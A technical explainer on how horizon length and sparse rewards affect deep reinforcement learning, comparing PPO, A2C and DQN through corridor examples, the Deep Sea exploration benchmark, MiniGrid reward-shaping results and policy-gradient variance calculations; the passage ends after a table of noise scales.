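# How Game Length and Sparse Rewards Affect Deep Reinforcement Learning, and How PPO, A2C and DQN Compare

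## Episodes, sparse rewards and how PPO, A2C and DQN learn

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop in which the agent takes an action, receives an observation from its environment, and uses that observation to choose the next action. Some steps bring a reward, which is a number such as the change in a game's score. The goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions or to predict how well each action will turn out.

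Training usually gets harder when a task takes more decisions and when rewards are rarer, but there is no single agreed explanation. Random play may hardly ever find the reward, noise may obscure the learning signal, or errors may build up in the agent's predictions. Length may also not be the cause, and may only tend to occur alongside other difficulties. The explanation matters when choosing an algorithm, because three standard ones, DQN, A2C and PPO, handle a rare reward quite differently.

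### A corridor with one reward

An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor N cells long. At each step it moves one cell forward and either goes straight or swerves into a parallel lane, which it can't leave and which has no reward at the end. If it goes straight N times in a row, it gets a reward of 1 on the last step. All other steps give a reward of 0.

The standard vocabulary, as Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set most of it out, fits this toy directly. The *state* is the agent's position, meaning its cell and lane. The *actions* are going straight and swerving. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run from cell 1 to the far end is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it, here N, is the *horizon*. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some step t onwards, where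 a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of waiting:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With the common setting γ = 0.99, a winning run through ten cells has a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, from the first cell.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy. The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

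If the corridor has ten cells, there is no discounting, and the agent flips a coin at every step, the value of cell 10 is 1/2 and the value of cell 1 is 1/1,024. Going straight in cell 10 has a Q-value of 1, so its advantage is 1/2. Going straight in cell 1 is just as necessary for the reward, but its advantage is only 1/1,024 because nine more coin flips must go the right way. Working out which earlier actions caused a reward is called *credit assignment*, and even in this small example the first move gets very little credit.

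### Three meanings of "sparse"

Most researchers would call the corridor's reward sparse. "Sparse" can mean that few steps carry any reward (low density), that the reward comes long after the action that caused it (long delay), or that random play seldom earns it (rarity). Small changes to a ten-cell corridor show that these are three different properties.

| Version of the corridor | Steps that pay in a winning episode | Steps from a decisive move to the reward | Chance that random play wins |
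|---|---|---|---|
| Every move must be straight | 1 of 10 | 0 to 9 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Only the first move matters | 1 of 10 | 9 | 1 in 2 |
| Only the last move matters | 1 of 10 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Only the last move matters, and every step also pays 0.01 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| A single cell with 1,024 exits, one of which pays | 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,024 |

Moving the decisive choice from the last cell to the first changes only the delay between that choice and the reward. Adding 0.01 to the reward at every step makes the reward dense but gives the agent no guidance, because it receives the 0.01 whatever it does. The cell with 1,024 exits has no delay and a horizon of one, but random play wins there exactly as rarely as in the original corridor.

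Published definitions differ in these ways. In *MDP Playground*, a testbed of small artificial tasks, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) call a reward sparse when it stays at zero until a single reward at the end of the episode. The testbed has separate settings for reward delay, for the length of the state sequence that earns a reward, and for "reward density", the fraction of possible sequences that are rewarded. Their experiments use eight states, two of which end the episode. This leaves 120 possible sequences of three different states, so a density of 0.25 would reward 30 of them. Reward density is therefore much closer to a measure of rarity than to a count of rewarded steps.

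*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. When rewards are only delayed, actions may cause them all the time, but they arrive later. Rajan and colleagues give the example of the video game *Space Invaders*, where a shot earns its reward some time after the agent fires it and nothing the agent does in between affects the hit. Rewards are sparse, in the survey's sense, when actions hardly influence the outcome except in rare instances.

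*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) reports the common wisdom that solving a sparse-reward task requires long-term credit assignment. It measures the length of credit assignment as the smallest number of steps after which the best action starts to show a higher total reward than the alternatives, taken at whichever state the policy visits where this number is largest. In the original corridor, that length is N, because going straight in cell 1 shows no benefit before the last step. When only the last move matters, the length is 1, although the reward is just as infrequent.

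Lengthening the original corridor makes all three properties worse at once. Going from ten cells to twenty halves the share of steps that give a reward, increases the longest delay from 9 steps to 19, and reduces the chance of winning with random actions from one in a thousand to one in a million. An experimenter who changes only N therefore learns very little about why an algorithm fails.

### DQN

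DQN (deep Q-network) is a value-based method that learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a first version on seven Atari games using only the screen image and the score. The version people now call DQN appeared in *Nature* in 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that it outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games.

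The learning rule rests on a simple identity. The best return available after an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted best return available from the next state. DQN turns this into a training target. For a step in which action a led from state s to state s′ and brought reward r, the target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. If the episode ended with that step, y is simply r. Training then changes the network's weights so as to shrink the squared gap (y − Q(s,a))². The target itself contains one of the network's own estimates, and the name for training one estimate towards another is *bootstrapping*.

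DQN stores each step in a *replay buffer* and trains on random draws from it, instead of learning from steps in the order they happen. The 2013 version kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 stored steps at a time. Mnih and colleagues argued that this lets one step serve in many updates, and that consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. They also wanted to break a feedback loop in which an agent whose best move is currently "left" collects mostly left-hand data, trains on it, and may get stuck. Kumaran and Hassabis called replay critical to DQN's success, and wrote that performance deteriorated severely without it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) adds that replay lets an agent learn from a rare experience more than once, which should matter when a win comes once in a thousand episodes.

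DQN can learn from old data because its target uses the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next. This makes it *off-policy*.

The 2015 version also computes the target y with an older copy of the network, called the *target network*, because each update to the network would otherwise shift y too. It refreshes this copy only occasionally. Mnih, Badia and colleagues also used a target network in their 2016 variants of Q-learning and refreshed it every 40,000 frames.

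DQN takes a random action with probability ε, because an agent that always chose the action with the highest Q-value would never test its low estimates for other actions. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there.

In 2025 and 2026, DQN serves mainly as a baseline and as the basis for later algorithms. The December 2025 edition of Murphy's textbook covers DQN and then several extensions, including double DQN, dueling DQN and Rainbow.

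### A2C

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the action probabilities directly and doesn't need a table of Q-values to choose actions. The policy is the actor. The *critic* is a learned estimate of V(s), used only to evaluate the actor's actions during training.

A2C began as A3C, which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in 2016. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy updates the shared network whenever it is ready. A2C, the synchronous version, waits for every copy to finish its stretch of play and then makes one averaged update. When OpenAI released an implementation of A2C, it reported that A2C did better than its own asynchronous versions and that it had seen no evidence that the noise from asynchrony helped.

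Each copy plays a short stretch with the current policy, usually five steps. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of every action in the stretch:

Â = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

In words: add up the rewards that actually arrived before the stretch ended, add the critic's estimate of what would have followed, and subtract what the critic expected at the outset. The network's weights then move in the direction

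Â ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The update moves the weights in this direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and a larger advantage of either sign moves them further. The same update also moves the critic's estimates towards the returns. A small bonus for randomness, the *entropy bonus*, keeps the policy from settling too early on one action.

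A2C then discards the batch, because the formula is valid only for actions that the current policy chose, and the update has changed the policy. *A2C*, a documentation page for the standard software library Stable-Baselines3, explains that the method uses multiple workers to avoid a replay buffer. Parallel copies of the game give A2C the varied data that DQN gets by sampling past experience at random.

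A2C is now used mostly for teaching and as a point of comparison. For example, *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (de la Fuente and Vidal Guerra, 2024) compares the Stable-Baselines3 versions of PPO, A2C and DQN on the Atari game *Breakout*.

### PPO

Discarding data after one use is wasteful, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a way to take several steps on the same batch without ruining the policy. Simply repeating the A2C update does not work well, and they warn that it often produces "destructively large policy updates".

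PPO keeps track of how far the policy has moved since it collected the batch. For each action in the batch it computes the ratio

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

which starts at 1. A ratio of 1.1 means that the action is now 10% more likely than when the agent took it. PPO then maximizes the average over the batch of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. This ε has nothing to do with DQN's; it sets the width of the permitted band, and the paper suggests 0.2.

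Suppose an action has a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage. Raising the probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that the clipped term is flat, so raising the probability further brings no gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.4. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms handles the case where earlier steps have mistakenly raised a bad action's probability. The unclipped term then applies, so clipping doesn't limit the correction. The limits of 0.6 and 0.4 apply only within one batch, because the next batch starts again from a ratio of 1.

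Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds (separately started training runs) on each. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no clipping or other penalty averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy.

PPO's batches are also much longer than A2C's. On Atari, "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" used 128 steps from each of eight copies of the game and made three passes over those 1,024 steps in chunks of 256, or twelve gradient steps per batch. On the robotics tasks, it used 2,048 steps and ten passes in chunks of 64, or 320 gradient steps. PPO usually computes its advantages with generalized advantage estimation, a formula that relies more on the critic and gives less weight to distant rewards than A2C's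 does.

Otherwise the two methods are closely related. When the ratio is 1, nothing is clipped and PPO's gradient is identical to A2C's. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A2C is a special case of PPO*. They set PPO to five-step batches and a single pass, matched the optimizer and the other settings, and trained both algorithms for 3,000 steps on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. The two trained networks were identical. They therefore describe published comparisons of PPO with A2C as essentially comparisons of two sets of PPO settings.

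PPO has the most active role of the three algorithms today. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular methods that learn from data collected by the current policy. PPO has since become a reference point for training language models. Murphy's 2025 edition covers it for this use alongside newer methods such as GRPO and DAPO, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective and removes the clipping.

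### The first updates in the corridor

The next example places PPO, A2C and DQN in the ten-cell corridor, with γ = 0.99. It assumes that value estimates start near zero, that policies start by choosing each action with nearly equal probability, and that an update in one cell doesn't affect the others. In real networks, each update also partly affects similar states.

Nearly all early episodes end without a reward. In such an episode, every DQN target is 0 plus 0.99 times roughly 0. The network already predicts this, so it barely changes, and the replay buffer gains ten more steps without a reward. A2C's advantages are also near zero, which leaves only the entropy bonus to change the policy, and it favours equal probabilities for all actions.

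The PPO implementation that Huang and colleagues describe rescales the advantages in each chunk of data to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When a batch contains no reward, the advantages reflect only the critic's random initial error, and rescaling enlarges that error to a standard deviation of 1. The policy can then drift for reasons unrelated to the corridor.

After a thousand episodes or so, random play wins once.

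For DQN the win puts ten steps in the buffer, nine of which have a reward of 0. The next update may not include the winning step at all, since the draw is random. When an update does include it, the target is 1, and the estimate for going straight in cell 10 rises. That is enough to settle the choice in cell 10, because DQN takes whichever action has the higher Q-value, however small the gap. Cells 1 to 9 get nothing yet. As Mnih and colleagues pointed out in 2016, a reward in this kind of learning directly affects only the state and action that led to it. Cell 9 has to wait until the target network's next refresh, cell 8 for the one after, and cell 1 for the ninth. (Versions of DQN that add up rewards over several steps shorten the wait.)

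A2C splits the same episode into two batches of five steps. When the first batch ends, in the middle of the corridor, no reward has arrived and the critic's estimate for cell 6 is still about zero. The advantages are therefore about zero, and A2C discards the five moves. The second batch contains the reward. Its advantages run from 0.96 for the move in cell 6 to 1 for the move in cell 10, so all five moves become somewhat more likely in a single update, and the critic's estimates for those cells rise too. The first half of the corridor benefits only when the agent next reaches cell 6, where the critic's estimate is now above zero and can stand in for the reward.

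PPO's batch of 128 steps per copy can hold a dozen complete episodes, so all ten winning moves will normally be in one batch. With the paper's usual settings, and before any rescaling, the advantage falls from 1 for the last move to about 0.58 for the first. The first gradient step is the same one A2C would take on this data. Further passes keep raising each move's probability until it reaches about 0.6, where clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. If all ten moves reach that probability, a single success raises the chance of winning an episode from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 165.

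From then on, the agent can learn even from an episode without a reward. Suppose it reaches cell 8 and swerves. In A2C or PPO, the critic now predicts a positive return from cell 8, the actual return is lower, and the negative advantage makes swerving there less likely. In DQN, the target for the swerve is still zero, but once updates have carried the reward's value back to cell 8, going straight has the higher Q-value, and the agent swerves there only when it explores at random.

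## The view that random play rarely finds the reward

In the ten-cell corridor, none of the three algorithms could learn much about going straight until random play happened to win an episode. On one view, this wait is the main reason long tasks with rare rewards are hard. An agent can't learn from a reward it has never received, and if winning takes a long run of correct moves, random play may not win within any realistic amount of training. On this view, the bottleneck is *exploration*, which means choosing actions that uncover useful information.

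### Deep Sea

The clearest evidence comes from Deep Sea, a small game designed to test exploration. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game, and *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) later included it in bsuite, DeepMind's collection of small diagnostic tests.

The agent starts in the top-left cell of an N by N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it falls, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves to the left carry none. If the agent goes right all N times, it gets a reward of 1, for a return of 0.99 after penalties. If it moves left even once, it can no longer reach the reward in that episode. The first action moves the agent right in some cells and left in others, and the second does the opposite. This mapping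 stays fixed, so the agent can learn it, but it can't win by repeating one action.

Random play wins with probability 2⁻ᴺ.

| Grid size N | Chance that random play wins an episode | Expected wins in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 10 |
| 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.6 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Yet the agent has very little to learn. Osband and colleagues describe an agent that goes right when it knows which action does so, and guesses otherwise. In every episode it learns which action goes right in at least one more cell on the winning path, so it finds the reward within N episodes, and in (N+1)/2 on average. At N = 50, this way of choosing actions takes about 25 episodes on average, compared with 10¹⁵ for random play in the same game.

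### Why all three algorithms stall

In the corridor, every losing episode had the same return, so advantages were near zero and Q-values stayed flat. Deep Sea is worse because its small penalties give losing episodes different returns, and those differences teach the agent to move away from the reward.

When N = 10, each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.001. Until its first win, the agent experiences only this small penalty for going right and no penalty for going left. DQN's Q-value for going right therefore settles slightly below its Q-value for going left, so the agent goes left except when it explores at random. The DQN in bsuite took a random action 5% of the time, and half of those actions would be moves to the right. Once it prefers left in all ten cells on the winning path, its chance of winning an episode is 0.025¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶, which is far lower than with random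 play.

In A2C and PPO, moves to the right get small negative advantages, so each update makes them slightly less likely. The entropy bonus counteracts this, but at best it restores purely random play. PPO's rescaling of advantages probably worsens the problem by enlarging the small differences between them.

Results at N = 10 fit this account. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that A2C and DQN each played 10,000 episodes without winning. Random play would win about ten times in that many episodes, and would have a 1 in 17,500 chance of never winning. Over those episodes, A2C's costs totaled 9.1 and DQN's 20.8. If every move to the right cost 0.001, as in bsuite, A2C went right in about 9% of its moves and DQN in about 21%, compared with half for random play.

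### Committing to a guess for a whole episode

The bsuite experiment tested A2C, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN on grids from N = 10 to N = 50, with 10,000 episodes at each size. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well, and its learning time grew gradually with N. The experiment did not include PPO, but there is no obvious reason why PPO would have done better than A2C, because both learn from the same uninformative advantages before the first win.

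*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) splits the end of DQN's network into several branches, or *heads*, and uses ten of them on Atari. Each head outputs a full set of Q-values, starts from different random weights and trains towards its own targets. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random. Until the episode ends, it takes whichever action has the highest Q-value from that head.

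The heads' value estimates converge for moves the agent has tried often, but can still differ for untried ones. Suppose the agent has reached the sixth cell of the winning path but has never gone right there. One head may overrate that move by chance. Bootstrapping then carries the inflated value back through cells 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, just as it would carry back a real reward. When the agent next follows that head, it goes right five times to reach the sixth cell and then tries the new move. If the move leads to no reward, training lowers the estimate and the agent stops trying it.

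In Bootstrapped DQN, following one head for a whole episode matters as much as having heads that disagree. Osband and colleagues compared it with two variants that used the same network on a chain-shaped task. One variant picked a new head at every step, and the other let the heads vote on each action. Neither variant coped with long chains. In bsuite, Bootstrapped DQN scored about the same as DQN on everything except exploration, so its success in Deep Sea doesn't come from being a better learner in general.

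It failed on large grids, though, when it had fewer than ten heads. The 2019 results suggested that it might keep scaling beyond N = 50, but O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, found that it suddenly failed at around that size. O'Donoghue also trained a plain actor-critic, a close relative of A2C, for up to 100,000 episodes, and it got no further than about N = 14. Random play would win about six times in 100,000 episodes at N = 14 and less than once at N = 17, so the actor-critic stopped succeeding at roughly the size where random play stops finding the reward. A version of the actor-critic that also rewarded the agent for taking actions with uncertain outcomes reached N = 100, with learning time growing as the square of N.

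More recent methods have made Deep Sea much easier to solve. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) reports solving grids up to N = 120 in a number of episodes roughly proportional to N. The most informative result is from *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, October 2026), which mixes imaginary steps into DQN's training data, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. These steps keep the Q-values of unvisited cells high. The agent also keeps its network fixed during each episode, so it acts on the same Q-value estimates throughout.

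At N = 20, with ten seeds per algorithm, plain DQN never found the reward in 10,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN needed about 5,210 episodes to solve the game, and the new method needed about 602. When Vashishtha removed the imaginary steps, the new method failed on all ten seeds, which is hard to explain except by poor exploration. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since the complete method took 397 episodes on average to first reach the reward and only about 200 more to reach it reliably.

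### Montezuma's Revenge and its successors

Deep Sea is artificial, but some Atari games pose a similar problem. The best known is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past ladders, drops and a moving skull to reach a key before scoring any points. Osband and colleagues reported in 2016 that DQN never received a reward there in 200 million frames. Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but didn't properly learn from the experience.

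Later work mostly relied on *novelty bonuses*, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. In random network distillation (RND), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2018, one network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is larger for screens unlike those the first network has trained on. PPO with this bonus beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore, from Uber AI Labs in 2019, scored far higher by returning to promising states saved in an archive and exploring from there. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, a value-based method with novelty bonuses, became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

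This history supports the exploration view because both a policy-gradient method and a value-based method made progress on these games once they explored differently. But it is weaker evidence than Deep Sea because Agent57 in particular changed many things besides exploration.

### A 2026 test with PPO

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In one condition, PPO received only the game's own sparse reward. Others added *reward shaping*, meaning extra rewards for intermediate steps such as picking up the key. People designed these rewards in some conditions. In others, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote them as code, either in a single attempt or with up to three revisions after short trial runs. A final condition used RND's novelty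 bonus.

Each condition had ten seeds and 3,000 training episodes, not counting the trial runs. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes for seven of the nine tasks.

| Task | No shaping | Hand-made shaping | Novelty bonus | Model-written, one attempt | Model-written, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 13.2% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
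| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.9% | 23.3% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The two DoorKey tasks differ only in grid size. PPO solves the small one without help and almost completely fails on the large one, but reaches 100% on the large one with hand-made shaping. More training does not replace shaping, as PPO reached only 4.7% after 4,500 episodes without it.

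Shaping leads the agent towards the goal, so this improvement is what the exploration view would predict. But shaping also shortens the delay between a good move and the next reward, which makes credit assignment easier. We can't tell from the improvement which of these effects mattered.

PPO without shaping still won 2.3% of episodes at the end of training, which fits poorly with this view. If it had won at that rate throughout, it would have had around 70 wins to learn from. The agent was evidently finding the reward without learning to win consistently. This is even more true in *KeyCorridor*, where it won nearly 12% of the time.

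A novelty bonus is closer to a pure test of exploration, since it contains no information about keys or doors. It did badly here, partly because of tuning. When Wang and colleagues cut the bonus to a tenth of its original size, PPO solved *DoorKey-5×5* on every seed. On *DoorKey-8×8*, none of the three sizes they tried got past 1%. Novelty may be a poor guide in that task, or 3,000 episodes may be too few for it to help. Either way, the result doesn't support the view that exploration was all PPO lacked.

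A dense reward helps little if it encourages the wrong behavior. One reward function that the language model wrote for *DoorKey-8×8* gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. Good reward functions worked reliably. When the researchers trained agents on five of the model's reward functions, using the same five seeds for each, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on this task, although with so few runs the plausible range is 66% to 100%.

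The model's revised rewards look much better than its first attempts, but the revision prompt also contained more advice. When Wang and colleagues gave the same advice in both conditions, they found no statistically reliable gain from revising, either with Haiku or with two stronger models. PPO did best without any extra rewards in *LavaGap* and *FourRooms*, and nothing worked in *MultiRoom-N6*.

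### Sparse games that yield to random exploration

Against this view, O'Donoghue points out that some of the most impressive results in deep reinforcement learning, including DQN on Atari, AlphaGo and OpenAI's *Dota 2* agent, used only simple random variation in the agent's actions. Go gives its only reward at the end of a game that may last hundreds of moves, so if exploration were the main obstacle, AlphaGo should have failed.

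Go gives a reward only at the end of each game, but rewards needn't be rare. When a program learns by playing against itself, both sides start out equally bad, so each wins, and is rewarded, in about half of the early games.

Osband and colleagues note that many Atari games also help the agent by giving small rewards that always mark part of the best route, so an agent that follows the points learns to play well. They add that random exploration would be hopeless if the agent got a small reward for dying. Deep Sea's penalties have a similar effect, steering the agent away from the large reward.

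Deep Sea is also unusually unforgiving of mistakes. In a 50-cell corridor with two actions per cell, where a wrong move only made the agent wait a step before trying again, random play would need about two tries per cell and reach the end in about 100 steps. The task would still take 50 correct decisions and have a single reward at the end, but the agent would get that reward in every episode that was long enough. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward Domains*, make the general point that sparse-reward environments differ in many features, many of which have a large effect on learning.

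The objection therefore narrows the exploration view without refuting it. Whether a task is hard in the way Deep Sea is depends on how often the agent's early, mostly random behaviour wins. Neither a long horizon nor sparse rewards is enough to make a task hard in this way.

### How to tell whether exploration is the obstacle

If exploration is the obstacle, changing how the agent chooses its actions should help a great deal. Improvements to how it learns, such as larger batches, a better critic or more accurate Q-value targets, should do almost nothing until the first win, because the data doesn't yet contain the reward. These improvements should help if the problem is instead noisy gradients or errors in learned values.

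If this view is right, learning curves should also differ widely between seeds. In a game like Deep Sea, each extra decision doubles the expected wait for a random win, and after 2ᴺ random episodes, where N is the number of decisions, there is still a 37% chance of not having won. Some seeds should therefore start improving early while others stay flat for several times as long. A curve that stays low although the agent keeps winning occasionally, as PPO's did on *DoorKey-8×8*, suggests a different problem.

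On this view, horizon should also have no effect once the chance of a random win is held fixed. Random play should take equally long to find the first reward in the single cell with 1,024 exits and in the ten-cell corridor. If the corridor then takes much longer to learn, something other than exploration must explain the difference.

Finally, PPO, A2C and DQN should all get stuck at roughly the same difficulty, because all three rely on undirected random moves to find the first reward. Those moves differ somewhat between the algorithms, and DQN can train on a win many times once it has one. But if one algorithm does much better than the others in a game that random play often wins, better exploration is probably not the reason.

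## The view that long episodes make policy gradients too noisy

PPO won 2.3% of its episodes on the larger *DoorKey* task but still didn't learn to win consistently, so finding the reward can't have been its only problem. A second view is that long episodes make policy-gradient updates too noisy. After each batch of episodes, a policy-gradient method estimates how to change the policy. In a long episode, it credits the final reward to many actions, most of which may not have affected the result. This undeserved credit cancels out over enough episodes but not over a single batch, and longer episodes contain more of it.

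### How the noise grows with length

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, plays one episode and estimates the gradient as

ĝ = R × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_H)

Here R is the final reward, H is the horizon, and xₜ, usually called a *score term*, is the ∇ log π(a|s) of A2C's update, which makes the action at step t more likely. The average of ĝ over infinitely many episodes equals the true gradient, but a single estimate can be far from it. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use a standard argument to bound that distance in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

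In any state, the score term averages to zero over the actions the policy might choose, because their probabilities add up to 1. An update that makes one action more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel when weighted by how often each action occurs.

Score terms from different steps are also uncorrelated. When the agent picks its action at step t, all the earlier terms are already fixed, and xₜ averages to zero whatever their values. The product of xₜ with any earlier term therefore also averages to zero.

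For uncorrelated terms with mean zero, the average squared length of the sum equals the sum of the average squared lengths. If each step contributes at most a constant C, the total is at most CH. Multiplying by a reward between 0 and 1 can't increase it, so the variance of ĝ is at most CH. Averaging over B independent episodes reduces this bound to CH/B.

The bound depends on the limit on the reward. If the reward at each step can be up to 1 and R is the total, R can be as large as H. Squaring R adds two more factors of H, so the bound becomes CH³.

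In the corridor where only the last move matters, most of the noise comes from the earlier moves. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per cell, the log-odds of going straight, and is initially equally likely to go straight or swerve. Each score term is then +1/2 for going straight or −1/2 for swerving. When the agent wins a ten-cell episode, REINFORCE reinforces all ten moves, although nine of them had no effect on the reward. The true gradient is 1/4 in cell 10 and zero in every other cell. For a corridor of N cells, the variance of the estimate, summed over cells, is N/8 − 1/16, which is 19 times the squared gradient at N = 10 and 199 times at N = 100.

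This ratio of variance to squared gradient, called the *noise scale*, is the number of episodes a batch needs for signal and noise to be equal.

PPO and A2C usually fix the batch size in steps, which makes long episodes more of a problem. PPO's 1,024-step batch on Atari would hold about 100 ten-step episodes but only about ten 100-step episodes. With REINFORCE's estimate, the longer corridor would have ten times the noise per episode and a tenth as many episodes to average over, so the noise in the update would grow about a hundredfold relative to the signal.

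### Baselines, critics and generalized advantage estimation

The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward, so that the update uses R − b. This doesn't change the average estimate, because b is multiplied by a term that averages to zero. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that this holds only if b doesn't depend on the action being evaluated.

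In the ten-cell corridor, a baseline of 1/2 lowers the noise scale from 19 to 9, because losing episodes now provide information too. The reduction was far larger on Pendulum, a simulated task of swinging up a pole. At the start of training, Wei and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 70,000 with no baseline and about 10 when they subtracted the average reward of attempts from the same starting position.

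A single baseline fits worse as episodes get longer, because the chance of success changes along the way. Take an agent that answers questions by searching the web and succeeds half the time overall, but only 10% of the time after a failed search. After that failure, the average squared gap between the reward and a fixed baseline of 0.5 is 0.25. The gap would be 0.09 with a baseline of 0.1 and 0.10 with no baseline, so the fixed baseline makes the noise worse in that state. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, found that this mismatch could grow more severe as they allowed a search agent more turns.

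A critic solves this by giving each state its own baseline, V(s). That still leaves the luck of all the later actions in the return. To remove it, the critic has to stand in for part of the future as well, and this is what generalized advantage estimation (GAE) does. It starts from the change in prospects at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If δₜ is positive, things went better than the critic expected. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, write the advantage as a weighted sum of these error signals:

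Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves the observed return minus V(sₜ). At λ = 0, only the immediate change remains, and the critic's estimate replaces all later rewards.

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error signal 50 steps later gets a weight of about 0.047, and one 100 steps later gets about 0.002. The opening move of a 100-step episode therefore gets almost no credit for a first win at the end. It gets more only once the critic has learned to predict the win from earlier states.

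Relying on the critic also brings bias. If its estimates are wrong, the average update points in a wrong direction, and a larger batch doesn't correct that. (How errors in learned values arise and spread is a separate problem.)

In the corridor where only the last move matters, though, a perfect critic with λ = 0 gives the first nine moves an advantage of exactly zero, and the noise disappears at any length. Zheng and colleagues argue that the variance depends on the horizon even with a well-trained critic, because the gradient still sums H score terms. But they multiply every term by the same number, R − b, so their calculation describes training with one baseline per episode better than training with a good critic.

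### When every step has to be right

Under the linear bound, ten times the length needs at most about ten times the episodes. Many tasks scale much worse than that, because one mistake anywhere ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 10 steps without error in 35% of attempts, and 50 steps in 0.5%. In eight attempts at the 50-step task, it has only about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once.

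The original corridor is such a task, and the noise scales can be calculated exactly for a policy that flips a coin in every cell.

| Cells | Last move matters, no baseline | Last move matters, perfect critic | Every move matters, no baseline | Every move matters, perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 0 | 1,023 | about 100 |
| 20 | 39 | 0 | about 1 million | about 52,000 |
| 50 | 99 | 0 | about 10¹⁵ | about 2 × 10¹³ |

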